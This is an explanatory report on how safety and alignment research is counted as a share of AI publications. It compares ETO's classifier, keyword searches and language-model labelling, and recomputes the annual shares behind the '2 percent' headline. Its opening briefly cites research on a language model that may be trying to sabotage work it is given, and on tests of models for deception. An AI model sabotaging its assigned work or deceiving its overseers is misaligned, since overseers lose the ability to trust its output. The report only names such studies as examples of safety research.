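# Safety and alignment papers as a share of all AI publications

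## What is counted when safety papers are given as a share of AI papers?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through faults, misuse, or behaviour their makers never intended. Alignment research is the part of the field concerned with making a system's behaviour match human intentions and values. Safety researchers mostly publish in the same places as other AI researchers, so their papers can be counted as a share of all AI papers, and we can check whether that share has grown while AI research as a whole has expanded rapidly.

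Some papers clearly count as safety papers. *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) tests ways to get useful work out of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that may be trying to sabotage that work. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tests Google's models for skills such as deception and hacking.

Some papers count as safety research under one definition but not another. One example would be a paper that measures how badly an image classifier does on grainy or blurred photographs. Another is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial face-analysis software and found that its error rates differed by skin colour and gender. The definition from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would include both. It covers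 work aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real use while causing as little harm as possible, and its list of topics includes noisy input data and unwanted bias. Under the rules in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), neither paper is safety research, because the first is classified as reliability and the second as ethics.

ETO defines safety broadly, including robustness, explainability and often bias in any AI system, while Silva and Oduro limit it to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. But ETO's broader definition does not cover everything in the narrower one. Its rules exclude research agendas and make policy papers unlikely to qualify, whereas Silva and Oduro have a safety category for governance and policy.

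The share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers in the same collection and period. If an AI conference accepts 5,000 papers and 200 of them are about safety, the share is 4 percent.

### Where AI papers are counted

The widest collections are bibliographic databases, which gather records of articles (title, authors, abstract, references) from many sources. ETO uses one called the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds more than 280 million articles from arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens and Papers with Code, according to ETO's *Documentation*. That is too many for people to read and classify. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) proposed learning to identify AI papers from arXiv, where authors tag their own papers by subject. ETO trains a model on the tagged papers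 and runs it on the other articles that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract. The denominator is therefore also an estimate, and ETO warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

arXiv itself is an open server where most AI papers appear, often before peer review. Its main AI categories are cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.LG (machine learning) and cs.CL (computation and language). It has no category for safety. The server's *Category Taxonomy* places robustness, explanation and fairness inside cs.LG, together with the rest of machine learning, so a researcher who wants a numerator has to pick out the safety papers some other way. The denominator needs care as well, because a paper can carry several categories. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 computer science articles plus 15,395 cross-lists, which are papers from other subjects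 that also appear under computer science. The same thing happens between the AI categories, and anyone who adds up cs.AI, cs.LG and cs.CL without removing repeats will count some papers two or three times.

Machine learning researchers send much of their best work to three yearly conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52 percent. The ICML fact sheet for 2026 lists 6,552 accepted papers out of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6 percent (derived: 6,552 ÷ 24,661). Both counts cover main-track papers, which are peer-reviewed and accepted to the conference itself rather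 than to one of its workshops. ICML had 44 workshops in 2026.

Conferences publish lists of the papers they accept, so this denominator is close to exact. But conference counts miss a large part of safety work, which comes out only as workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which counts papers at these three conferences, acknowledges this limitation.

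The same paper can easily appear in ETO's data, on arXiv and in a count of ICLR papers. Suppose a team posts a paper on arXiv in October 2024 and submits it to ICLR, which publishes it in spring 2025. A bibliographic database may then receive a record from each. ETO's software treats two records as the same article if they agree on at least two of title, abstract, references and DOI (a permanent identifier), or on one of those plus the year or the authors' surnames. It also checks for near-identical text. It dates the merged article by the earliest year, so the paper counts towards 2024 in ETO's data and on arXiv, but towards 2025 in a count of ICLR papers.

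Matching different versions of the same paper does not always work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could not retrieve the full text of 45 ICML papers because their titles had changed so much between the first version and the final one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) left arXiv out of its study of twelve conferences partly to avoid counting work twice. A share avoids this problem only if its numerator and denominator come from the same collection, with duplicates removed.

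### How a paper gets its label

Keyword search is the oldest and easiest way to find safety papers. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review that argues for a broad view of the field, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following references from influential papers. After screening and reading, they kept 383, or about 14 percent (derived: 383 ÷ 2,783). Words like these also have other uses; "alignment", for instance, can mean lining up two images.

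A keyword can also become less specific to safety over time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard step in building chatbots. The number of matching arXiv papers rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, but safety research may account for very little of that growth.

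A labelling method can be judged by its recall, the fraction of true safety papers it finds, and its false-positive rate, the fraction of other papers it wrongly labels as safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their safety keywords on a hand-labelled set of papers and measured a recall of 90.67 percent and a false-positive rate of 41.3 percent. The false-positive rate cannot be that high for AI papers in general, because only about 12 percent of the 102,329 papers in their full collection matched any keyword, for safety or for ethics. A third of the test set was ethics papers, which share a good deal of vocabulary with safety papers. Even so, when Roytburg and Miller had a language model check the papers that matched in the full collection, it rejected nearly half of them.

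When safety papers are rare, even a small false-positive rate distorts their measured share considerably. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 AI papers, 200 are about safety, a true share of 2 percent. A method with 80 percent recall finds 160 of them. If it also mislabels 1 percent of the other 9,800 as safety papers, it adds 98 false positives, and the measured share is 2.6 percent. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it adds 490, and the measured share is 6.5 percent.

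A classifier, in the broad sense, is any program that labels papers as safety or not from their titles and abstracts, and a trained classifier learns to do this from examples. ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them keyword patterns, used them to label a larger set of articles, and trained a statistical model on the result. The model identified 79.8 percent of the papers that people had labeled as safety (its recall), and 73.1 percent of the papers it marked as safety had that label (its precision).

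The newest method is to have a large language model classify each paper from its title and abstract, following written instructions. For the 2026 count of the three conferences, DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 55,794 accepted papers as safety, reliability, ethics or general capabilities. Written instructions replace the keywords used in earlier counts and can make finer distinctions. Roytburg and Miller told their model to include a paper on making language models less likely to produce harmful content, but to exclude one on protecting a system from ordinary cyberattacks.

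In a first pass through 69,290 papers from ten conferences, Silva and Oduro kept the 3,172 that might be about safety. In a second pass, they assessed how central safety was to each paper and confirmed 2,182. Requiring safety to be more central reduced the numerator by 31 percent (derived: 990 ÷ 3,172), with no change in the definition. As a check, they ran samples through a model from another company. One of the two researchers judged every case where the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of 131. This check cannot catch a paper that both models got wrong.

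### Growth in papers and growth in share

A growth factor is the count at the end of a period divided by the count at its start. Growth of 300 percent is a factor of 4, since the original amount is still there and three times as much has joined it. Write S for safety papers and A for all AI papers, with 0 for the start of the period and 1 for the end. The growth factor of the share is then

(S₁ ÷ A₁) ÷ (S₀ ÷ A₀) = (S₁ ÷ S₀) ÷ (A₁ ÷ A₀)

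The growth factor of the share equals the growth factor of safety papers divided by the growth factor of all AI papers. This holds for any collection and any definition, as long as neither changes over the period.

Here is an invented case. A collection starts with 100 safety papers among 10,000 AI papers, a share of 1 percent. Some years later there are 400 safety papers. What has happened to the share depends entirely on the denominator:

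| All AI papers at the end | Growth factor, AI papers | Growth factor, safety papers | Growth factor, share | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 4 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 1% |
| 80,000 | 8 | 4 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | 0.5% |

Safety papers quadruple in every row, but their share of all AI papers doubles, stays flat or halves, depending on how much the total grows. A report that safety research "grew by 300 percent" therefore doesn't show how its share changed.

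### Shares pooled over several years

Some published shares cover several years at once. A window share divides all the safety papers of a period by all its AI papers, where an annual share does this for a single year. ETO's figure of about two percent, for example, accompanies a count that runs from 2018 to 2023. Pooling gives steadier numbers when there are few papers, but it can hide the very change that a reader wants to know about. In the invented table below, AI papers grow in the same way throughout and safety papers follow three different courses:

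| Year | All AI papers | Safety papers, share rising | Safety papers, share flat | Safety papers, share falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| 2 | 20,000 | 300 (1.5%) | 400 (2%) | 600 (3%) |
| 3 | 30,000 | 600 (2%) | 600 (2%) | 600 (2%) |
| 4 | 40,000 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 800 (2%) | 400 (1%) |
| All four years | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |

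The share over the whole window is 2 percent in each case, although the annual share grew by a factor of 2.5 in one case and fell to a quarter of its initial level in another.

Even if the window is updated each year, its share lags behind the annual share when that share is rising. If the rise continues into a fifth year, with 1,500 safety papers among 50,000, the annual share is 3 percent. The window for years 2 to 5 then holds 3,400 safety papers among 140,000, or 2.4 percent. Rounded to a whole number, this is still "about 2 percent", although the annual share has tripled from its starting level.

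## Where does the two percent figure come from, and did it conceal a rise?

Earlier counts of safety papers measured growth but not share. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas. These included explainability, fairness, privacy and value alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match people's own. They adjusted their search terms in Scopus until sampling suggested that about 90 percent of the results were relevant, then ran the same searches in the other two databases.

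Juric and colleagues found a marked rise in papers from 2015 on, mostly in interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. "Fuzzy systems" was a keyword on 929 of the papers and "genetic algorithms" on 738, so a fair part of the collection probably came from older branches of AI. They did not count AI papers in general over the same years, so their counts can't show whether safety grew faster than the rest of AI. They also listed the growing number of places to publish among the possible distortions in their results.

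In May 2023 ETO launched its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research output by topic, and gave the safety share of English-language AI research as an example of what users could look up. The 2 percent figure, which made the news in April 2024, is the share for 2017 to 2022 as a whole. The totals ETO published alongside it imply that the annual share nearly doubled over those years.

### How ETO picks out safety articles

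ETO counts an article as safety research only if one model labels it as AI research and a second model labels it as safety research. The denominator is every article with the AI label. ETO also gives that label to any article that its separate models class as computer vision, language processing or robotics, even if the main AI model did not. This broad labeling enlarges the denominator, which lowers the safety share.

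Both models need an English title or abstract, so articles published only in Chinese are missing from both the safety count and the AI total. ETO warns that its coverage of Chinese journals has got worse since organisations outside China lost access to some sources. Across all disciplines, 51 percent of the articles in the corpus have no abstract, so the models can use at most the title to classify them.

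The second model imitates people applying ETO's written definition, which covers only articles whose main subject is safety and whose connection to safety is direct. An article arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian ethics would probably not count, but one describing a method for making a system follow utilitarian values probably would. An article on a new training method that makes models more accurate in general would probably not count, though accuracy has some bearing on safety. An article on how widespread use of AI might destabilise some governments would probably not count either, because that harm does not come directly from a particular system's actions.

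Within those conditions, ETO's definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment and bias, as well as testing systems where people use them, training their users and developers, and building systems that coordinate well with humans. It leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, polls of AI researchers, and the use of AI against problems such as crime or computer intrusion. Juric and colleagues counted privacy and ethics, so even two broad definitions can differ on whole areas. In doubtful cases, ETO assumes that an article is not about safety.

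CSET staff tested the definition on real articles and revised it over several rounds. For the classifier, ETO then combined its 2,806 hand-labelled articles with 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split them into 70 percent for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for development.

ETO used the development articles to write its 83 rough rules, or labelling functions. Each rule votes on whether an article is about safety, or abstains. Of the rules, 69 check for words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and 14 depend on which group of similar articles it belongs to. ETO kept only rules whose votes were correct at least 74 percent of the time on the development articles. The rules covered 99 percent of those articles, with an average of about five votes per article, and conflicted on roughly a tenth.

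Software combined the votes into provisional labels for the training articles. The final classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a label, trained on these labeled articles. ETO ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

On the validation articles, the classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 76.3 percent for safety articles. The average F1 over safety and other articles was 82.5 percent, so the score for other articles was 88.7 percent (derived: 2 × 82.5 − 76.3). If ETO split the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, these scores are based on about 420 of them (derived: 0.15 × 2,806). A much higher score would be hard to interpret, since people applying the definition often disagreed with one another. Classification errors of this size can make a share as small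 as 2 percent too high or too low.

ETO's rules for separating safety articles from others took publication year into account, presumably because safety work is more common in recent years. A rule of that kind can affect the trend as well as the level, by building a little growth into the provisional labels. ETO's documentation does not list the date rules separately, so it is hard to say how much this matters. The effect is probably small, because the labels also depend on dozens of other rules.

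### The figure for 2017 to 2022

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 percent over the period. It estimated that safety was "only 2%" of all AI research. A companion post, *The state of global AI research*, gave the denominator of about 1.2 million AI articles over the same six years and reported growth of 121 percent.

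Dividing the published number of safety articles by the published number of all AI articles gives 2.5 percent (derived: 30,000 ÷ 1,200,000), slightly above the headline 2 percent. The difference looks like rounding. ETO put computer vision at about 400,000 articles and 32 percent of the total, which implies a total nearer 1.25 million (derived: 400,000 ÷ 0.32). With that total, the safety share is 2.4 percent (derived: 30,000 ÷ 1,250,000), which rounds to 2 percent.

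Semafor, which first reported the 2 percent figure, also gave figures for two countries. Of 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, 5 percent were about safety, compared with 1 percent for China. Semafor also reported that the definition of safety was broad, that the number of safety papers had more than quadrupled, and that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

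Other outlets kept less of this. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) changed the figure to "less than 2%". ETO's totals rule that out, since 2 percent of 1.2 million is 24,000 and ETO counted more safety papers than that. OODA Loop, relaying an Axios report, wrote that safety made up just 2 percent of AI research despite growing 315 percent.

The growth figures are needed to tell whether the share rose, because a single percentage for all six years can't show a change. That "despite", which ETO's own post also used, makes it easy to suppose that the growth had not raised the share.

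### What happened to the annual share

Between 2017 and 2022, the annual number of safety papers grew by 315 percent, a factor of 4.15, while the number of all AI papers grew by 121 percent, a factor of 2.21. The annual share of safety papers therefore grew by a factor of 1.88 (derived: 4.15 ÷ 2.21). The calculation requires no assumption about the years in between.

Of the four topics in ETO's companion post, only safety increased its share of AI research. Computer vision grew exactly as fast as AI research overall, so its share stayed flat. Language processing grew by 104 percent, but its share fell to 0.92 of its starting level (derived from 2.04 ÷ 2.21). Robotics grew by 54 percent, and its share fell to 0.70 of its starting level (derived from 1.54 ÷ 2.21).

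Estimating the share in each year requires an assumption, and the simplest is that each count grew by a constant annual factor. Over the five years from 2017 to 2022, safety articles would then have grown by a factor of 1.329 a year (the fifth root of 4.15) and AI articles by 1.172 (the fifth root of 2.21).

Under constant growth, the total for six years is the first year's count multiplied by 1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵, where g is the yearly factor. That sum is 13.72 for safety and 9.25 for AI. The count for 2017 is then about 2,190 safety articles (derived: 30,000 ÷ 13.72) among about 129,700 AI articles (derived: 1,200,000 ÷ 9.25). Multiplying up year by year gives the rest of this table, all of it derived:

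| Year | Safety articles | All AI articles | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |

These are estimates of what ETO's yearly counts would have looked like if growth had been smooth. Different assumptions change them only a little. If each count had instead risen by a fixed number of articles every year, the share would have gone from 1.6 to 2.9 percent. With constant percentage growth and a denominator of 1.25 million, it would have gone from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. The share was therefore probably about 3 percent by the last year of the window, compared with the 2 percent reported in headlines.

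Missing data could have exaggerated the rise, because the latest years were probably incomplete when the first release came out. Missing articles affect the share only if safety articles and other AI articles are missing at different rates. If safety researchers post more of their work as preprints, and databases add preprints faster than journal articles, the 2022 share would look too high until the remaining articles were added. ETO has not published a test of this.

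### The figure for 2018 to 2023

A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and growth of 312 percent, with an especially big jump in 2023. The share was still about 2 percent because, ETO explained, AI research as a whole was growing too.

That is true, but it doesn't mean the annual share was flat. The share in 2023 would equal the share in 2018 only if AI articles had grown as fast as safety articles, by a factor of 4.12. Between 2017 and 2022, they grew by a factor of 2.21. That period has five of its six years in common with 2018 to 2023, so AI publishing would have needed an extraordinary 2023 to reach 4.12. If AI articles also grew by a factor of 2.21 between 2018 and 2023, the annual share rose by a factor of 1.86 (derived: 4.12 ÷ 2.21), almost the same as before.

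The post's "about 2%" is hard to check because the post gives no total for AI research. The total must have been at least 1.8 million for 45,000 articles to round to 2 percent (derived: 45,000 ÷ 0.025). Extending the table above by a year of constant growth gives only 1.4 million AI articles for 2018 to 2023 (derived: 1,200,000 − 130,000 + 336,000), and a share of 3.2 percent (derived: 45,000 ÷ 1,400,000). Either ETO had by then found many more AI articles from earlier years, or "about 2%" loosely described a share nearer 3 percent.

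### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The Almanac's country tables give the number of articles with at least one author in each country, and that number as a percentage of the world total. Dividing the number by the percentage gives an estimate of the world total, to within rounding error.

ETO's safety page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21 percent of the total. Since that percentage is rounded from a value between 20.5 and 21.5, the total must be between about 55,000 and 57,700 (derived: 11,829 ÷ 0.215 and 11,829 ÷ 0.205). Germany's 2,588 articles, listed as 5 percent, lower the upper limit to about 57,500 (derived: 2,588 ÷ 0.045).

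The same method works on ETO's page for all AI research, which lists 459,932 articles for China (25 percent) and 261,681 for the United States (14 percent). Both percentages fit a total between 1.80 and 1.88 million (derived from 261,681 ÷ 0.145 and 459,932 ÷ 0.245). As a rough check, ETO's announcement describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as "roughly 10%" of English-language AI research, which would make the total around 2 million.

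Safety's share for 2019 to 2024 is therefore between 2.9 and 3.2 percent (derived: 55,000 ÷ 1,880,000 and 57,500 ÷ 1,800,000). The share for 2024 alone was probably higher, because this figure also pools several years and safety has been growing faster than AI as a whole in the two largest producers.

The growth columns show how much faster:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
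| Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | 35% | 119% |
| Growth factor of the share (derived) | 1.66 ÷ 1.35 = 1.23 | 4.65 ÷ 2.19 = 2.12 |
| Window share, 2019–2024 (derived) | 11,829 ÷ 261,681 = 4.5% | 6,772 ÷ 459,932 = 1.5% |
| Annual share in 2019, smooth growth (derived) | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Annual share in 2024, smooth growth (derived) | 5.0% | 1.9% |

The last two rows use the same constant-growth method as the table for 2017 to 2022. Safety's share rose by about a quarter in the United States and more than doubled in China, from a very low base. China's share was still much lower than the United States' at the end, at least in English. ETO's data do not cover work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese.

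The number of American safety articles grew by 66 percent, the slowest growth among the ten countries with the most safety articles. Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada all more than doubled their output, and India's grew by 1,481 percent. The country tables do not give a world growth rate, because at least two-fifths of the safety articles have no recorded author in any of the ten countries. Some of these articles are missing the author's affiliation.

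China's large output also holds down the world share. China produces far more AI articles than America, its output is growing faster, and a smaller share of its AI research is about safety. Under the smooth-growth estimate, the two countries together had about 1,970 safety articles among 87,300 AI articles in 2019 and 4,630 among 159,900 in 2024, counting articles with authors in both countries twice. Their combined share rose from 2.3 to 2.9 percent, a factor of 1.29 (derived: 2.90 ÷ 2.25). China's share rose by a factor of 2.12, but its part of the two countries' AI output also grew, from 57 to 68 percent. The world share can therefore rise modestly while the share in a country that produces a quarter of the articles rises much more steeply.

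### Why the three releases do not form a time series

The window shares (2.4 or 2.5 percent, then "about 2", then 3) are not reliable evidence of a trend. Even the first and third windows have four years in common, and, more seriously, ETO changed the underlying data.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes the largest revision, made in 2025. (MAC is the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind the Almanac.) ETO built new software for identifying authors' institutions, which added more than 3.5 million country and 3 million organisation affiliations and corrected others. It also removed the records of Web of Science, a commercial database, losing roughly 7 percent of the publications in the corpus. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures, but the corrected affiliations lowered some countries' publication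 counts.

The American figures show what this does to comparisons between releases:

| Window | Safety articles, world | With an American author | American safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 (derived: 0.40 × 30,000) |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 (derived: 0.30 × 45,000) |
| 2019–2024 | 55,000–57,500 (derived) | 21% | 11,829 |

By these numbers, the American part of safety research halved in two steps. A real fall of that size is very unlikely because the windows overlap so heavily. Within the latest release, American safety output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, yet that release contains slightly fewer American articles than the first release, whose window was two years earlier.

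Comparing releases is also misleading for the American safety share. In the first release, 18 percent of the 1.2 million AI articles had American authors, so safety made up about 5.6 percent of American AI research (derived: 12,000 ÷ 216,000). In the latest release, the share is 4.5 percent. The two figures suggest a fall, but the growth rates within the latest release show that the share rose by about a quarter.

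The world totals are also hard to reconcile. ETO's second release drops 2017 and adds 2023, and its total is 15,000 higher. If the counts for 2018 to 2022 did not change between releases, 2023 must have had 15,000 more safety articles than 2017. The smooth-growth table gives 2,200 for 2017, so the 2023 count would be about 17,200.

The published growth factors then imply about 4,200 papers in 2018 (17,200 ÷ 4.12) and about 9,100 in 2022 (2,200 × 4.15). That leaves 14,500 for 2019 through 2021, or about 4,800 a year. Safety research would have nearly doubled in 2018, barely grown for three years, and then nearly doubled in both 2022 and 2023.

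This is possible, and ETO did report a big jump in 2023. But it is more likely that ETO had added articles from earlier years in the meantime, as it does continuously for every year in the corpus. Subtracting one release from another to isolate a single year is unreliable for the same reason. Growth rates within a single release are better evidence, because ETO measured both ends of the period with the same sources and models.

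### Can ETO's open labels give annual shares?

ETO's posts on these releases don't give a share for any single year, but readers can compute one from its public data. The full corpus is closed because part of it is under commercial licences, but the labels are public for one large component, OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works. ETO publishes a table with a row for every work in OpenAlex and columns showing whether its models classed the work as AI and as AI safety. CSET (2026) released version 5.17.0 of the table, a 2.8-gigabyte compressed file, on 25 May 2026.

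The table has no column for publication year, so the calculation takes a few steps:

1. Match each work's identifier to its record in OpenAlex to get the year.
2. For each year, count the works labelled as AI. Works without an English title or abstract have no label and drop out.
3. Among those, count the works labelled as AI safety.
4. Divide the second count by the first.

According to CSET's description of an earlier version, the labels cover works published after 2009, so a series could start in 2010. Every year would come from the same version of the data, so revisions between releases would not distort the trend. The series would also replace the smooth-growth estimates above with actual counts, including for 2023, when ETO saw the jump.

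The results would not match the Almanac exactly, because OpenAlex is only one of five sources in ETO's corpus, and anyone using the open labels has to rely on OpenAlex's records and dates instead of ETO's merged ones. The last two years would still be incomplete, and the classifier's mistakes would carry over because the classifier is the same.

The classifier may also be out of date for recent years. ETO introduced it with the Almanac in May 2023, and its documentation describes no retraining on newer articles. Many of its rules match particular words, and the vocabulary of safety research has changed since then. If the classifier misses newer kinds of safety work, an annual series would understate the share in 2024 and 2025, when the trend is of most interest. Testing the classifier on a new sample of hand-labelled articles from those years would show whether it misses such work.

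ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* is a simpler source for part of the denominator. This open dataset gives the number of AI articles for each country and year, and flags years that ETO considers incomplete. Its yearly counts could replace the smooth-growth estimates of American and Chinese AI output. The country counts can't simply be added to get a world total, because an article with authors in three countries counts once for each of them.

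## What share of papers at the major AI conferences is about safety?

Under a narrow definition, 8.3 percent of the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 were about safety. In 2023, the share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS was 1.5 percent. Counts that use keywords and looser definitions start much higher and rise much less.

Conference counts give a share for each year, which ETO's published figures do not. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The five are ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), which did not meet in 2014. A topic therefore needed about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014 to keep its share (12,026 ÷ 1,206).

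### ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019 to 2026

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) provides the longest annual series. Its developers used a language model to label 55,794 accepted papers, revising their instructions until the labels fitted their criteria. The safety category covers only misalignment and the risks of frontier systems, while truthfulness and explainability fall under reliability. The developers publish the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up why a paper counts as safety.

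| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | Growth factor of the share from this year to 2026 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 25 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 11.8 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 12.6 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8.7 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | |

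From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 111 (derived: 999 ÷ 9) and the number of accepted papers by a factor of 4.4 (derived: 11,979 ÷ 2,701). Safety papers' share of accepted papers therefore grew by a factor of 25 (derived: 111 ÷ 4.435).

That factor of 25 depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019 that the model labelled as safety. If the model had labelled five more of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, the share would have grown by a factor of 16 (derived: 25 × 9 ÷ 14). With five fewer, the factor would be 56 (derived: 25 × 9 ÷ 4). Measuring from 2020 instead of 2019 more than halves the factor of 25. Measured from 2023, the share grew by a factor of 5.5, and five more safety papers in that year would lower this only to 5.2 (derived: 5.465 × 101 ÷ 106).

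Percentage points are less sensitive to the starting year. The share rose by 8.0 points from 2019 to 2026 and by 6.8 points from 2023 to 2026 (derived: 8.34 − 0.33 and 8.34 − 1.53), so about 85 percent of the rise came after 2023. At the 2023 share, ICLR and ICML would have accepted about 183 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999 (derived: 0.01526 × 11,979).

The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which meets in December. This could change the share if NeurIPS differed from the other two conferences, but so far the three have had similar shares. If NeurIPS accepts 5,290 main-track papers in 2026, as it did in 2025, and 6.1 percent of them are about safety, the average for all three conferences in 2025, the 2026 share would be 7.7 percent (derived: (999 + 323) ÷ (11,979 + 5,290)). For 2026 to show no rise over 2025, NeurIPS would have to accept only about 50 safety papers, or less than 1 percent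 of its total, so a full count will almost certainly show another rise.

The share for the whole period is 4.2 percent (derived: 2,328 ÷ 55,794), about half the share in 2026.

These numbers count only accepted papers. Acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20 and 30 percent, so the total number of papers grew mostly because submissions did. The number of safety papers could have grown because researchers submitted more of them or because reviewers accepted a larger fraction, and a list of accepted papers doesn't show which.

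### Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro counted papers at the same three conferences and seven others: AAAI, three conferences on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Of the 69,290 main-track papers they counted, 76.5 percent came from machine learning conferences, 21.1 percent from language-processing conferences and 2.5 percent from ethics conferences.

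The papers were screened in two passes. The first kept papers when there was doubt, and the second dropped those in which safety was only a side note.

The classification of many technical papers depends on their rules for borderline cases. Work on resistance to deliberately misleading inputs counts as safety for language models but as reliability for ordinary image classifiers. Work on how models reason or represent information counts as safety, even for toy models. Attacks that extract private training data from a language model count as safety, while methods for training on private data without exposing it count as ethics.

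The results are very close to those for the three conferences:

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| Growth factor of the share, 2020–2025 (derived) | 8.6 | 13.0 |

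Silva and Oduro's totals imply 126 safety papers among 16,935 for 2021 and 2022 combined, or 0.7 percent (derived: 2,182 − 34 − 160 − 580 − 1,282 = 126). The growth factor is larger for the ten conferences mostly because their share was low in 2020, when the two series differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The three conferences supply 59 percent of Silva and Oduro's papers (derived: 40,885 ÷ 69,290), so the two studies largely labelled the same papers. Both also used nearly the same four classes and closely related models (DeepSeek V4 Flash for the Tracker and two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the ten conferences). If these models tend to misclassify some kind of paper, both series probably contain the error. The comparison does suggest that the rise was not limited to the three conferences.

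The denominators are easier to check. The two studies have the same total number of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and their totals for 2024 and 2025 differ by less than 1 percent. For 2021, the Tracker has 298 more papers. Using the smaller total would raise that year's share from 0.66 to 0.71 percent (derived: 31 ÷ 4,376) but would not change the trend.

How strictly safety is defined matters much more, especially for the growth factor. According to Silva and Oduro, the share after the first pass was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. They conclude that their cautious first pass did not produce the trend, since both lines have the same shape. This is true of the rise in percentage points, but not of the growth factor. Adding 1.5 points to both ends gives a rise from 2.0 to 7.9 percent, a factor of 4.0, and adding 2 points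 gives 2.5 to 8.4 percent, a factor of 3.4 (both derived). The share therefore grew thirteenfold for papers in which safety is at least one of the main goals, but only by a factor of three or four if papers with safety as a side note also count.

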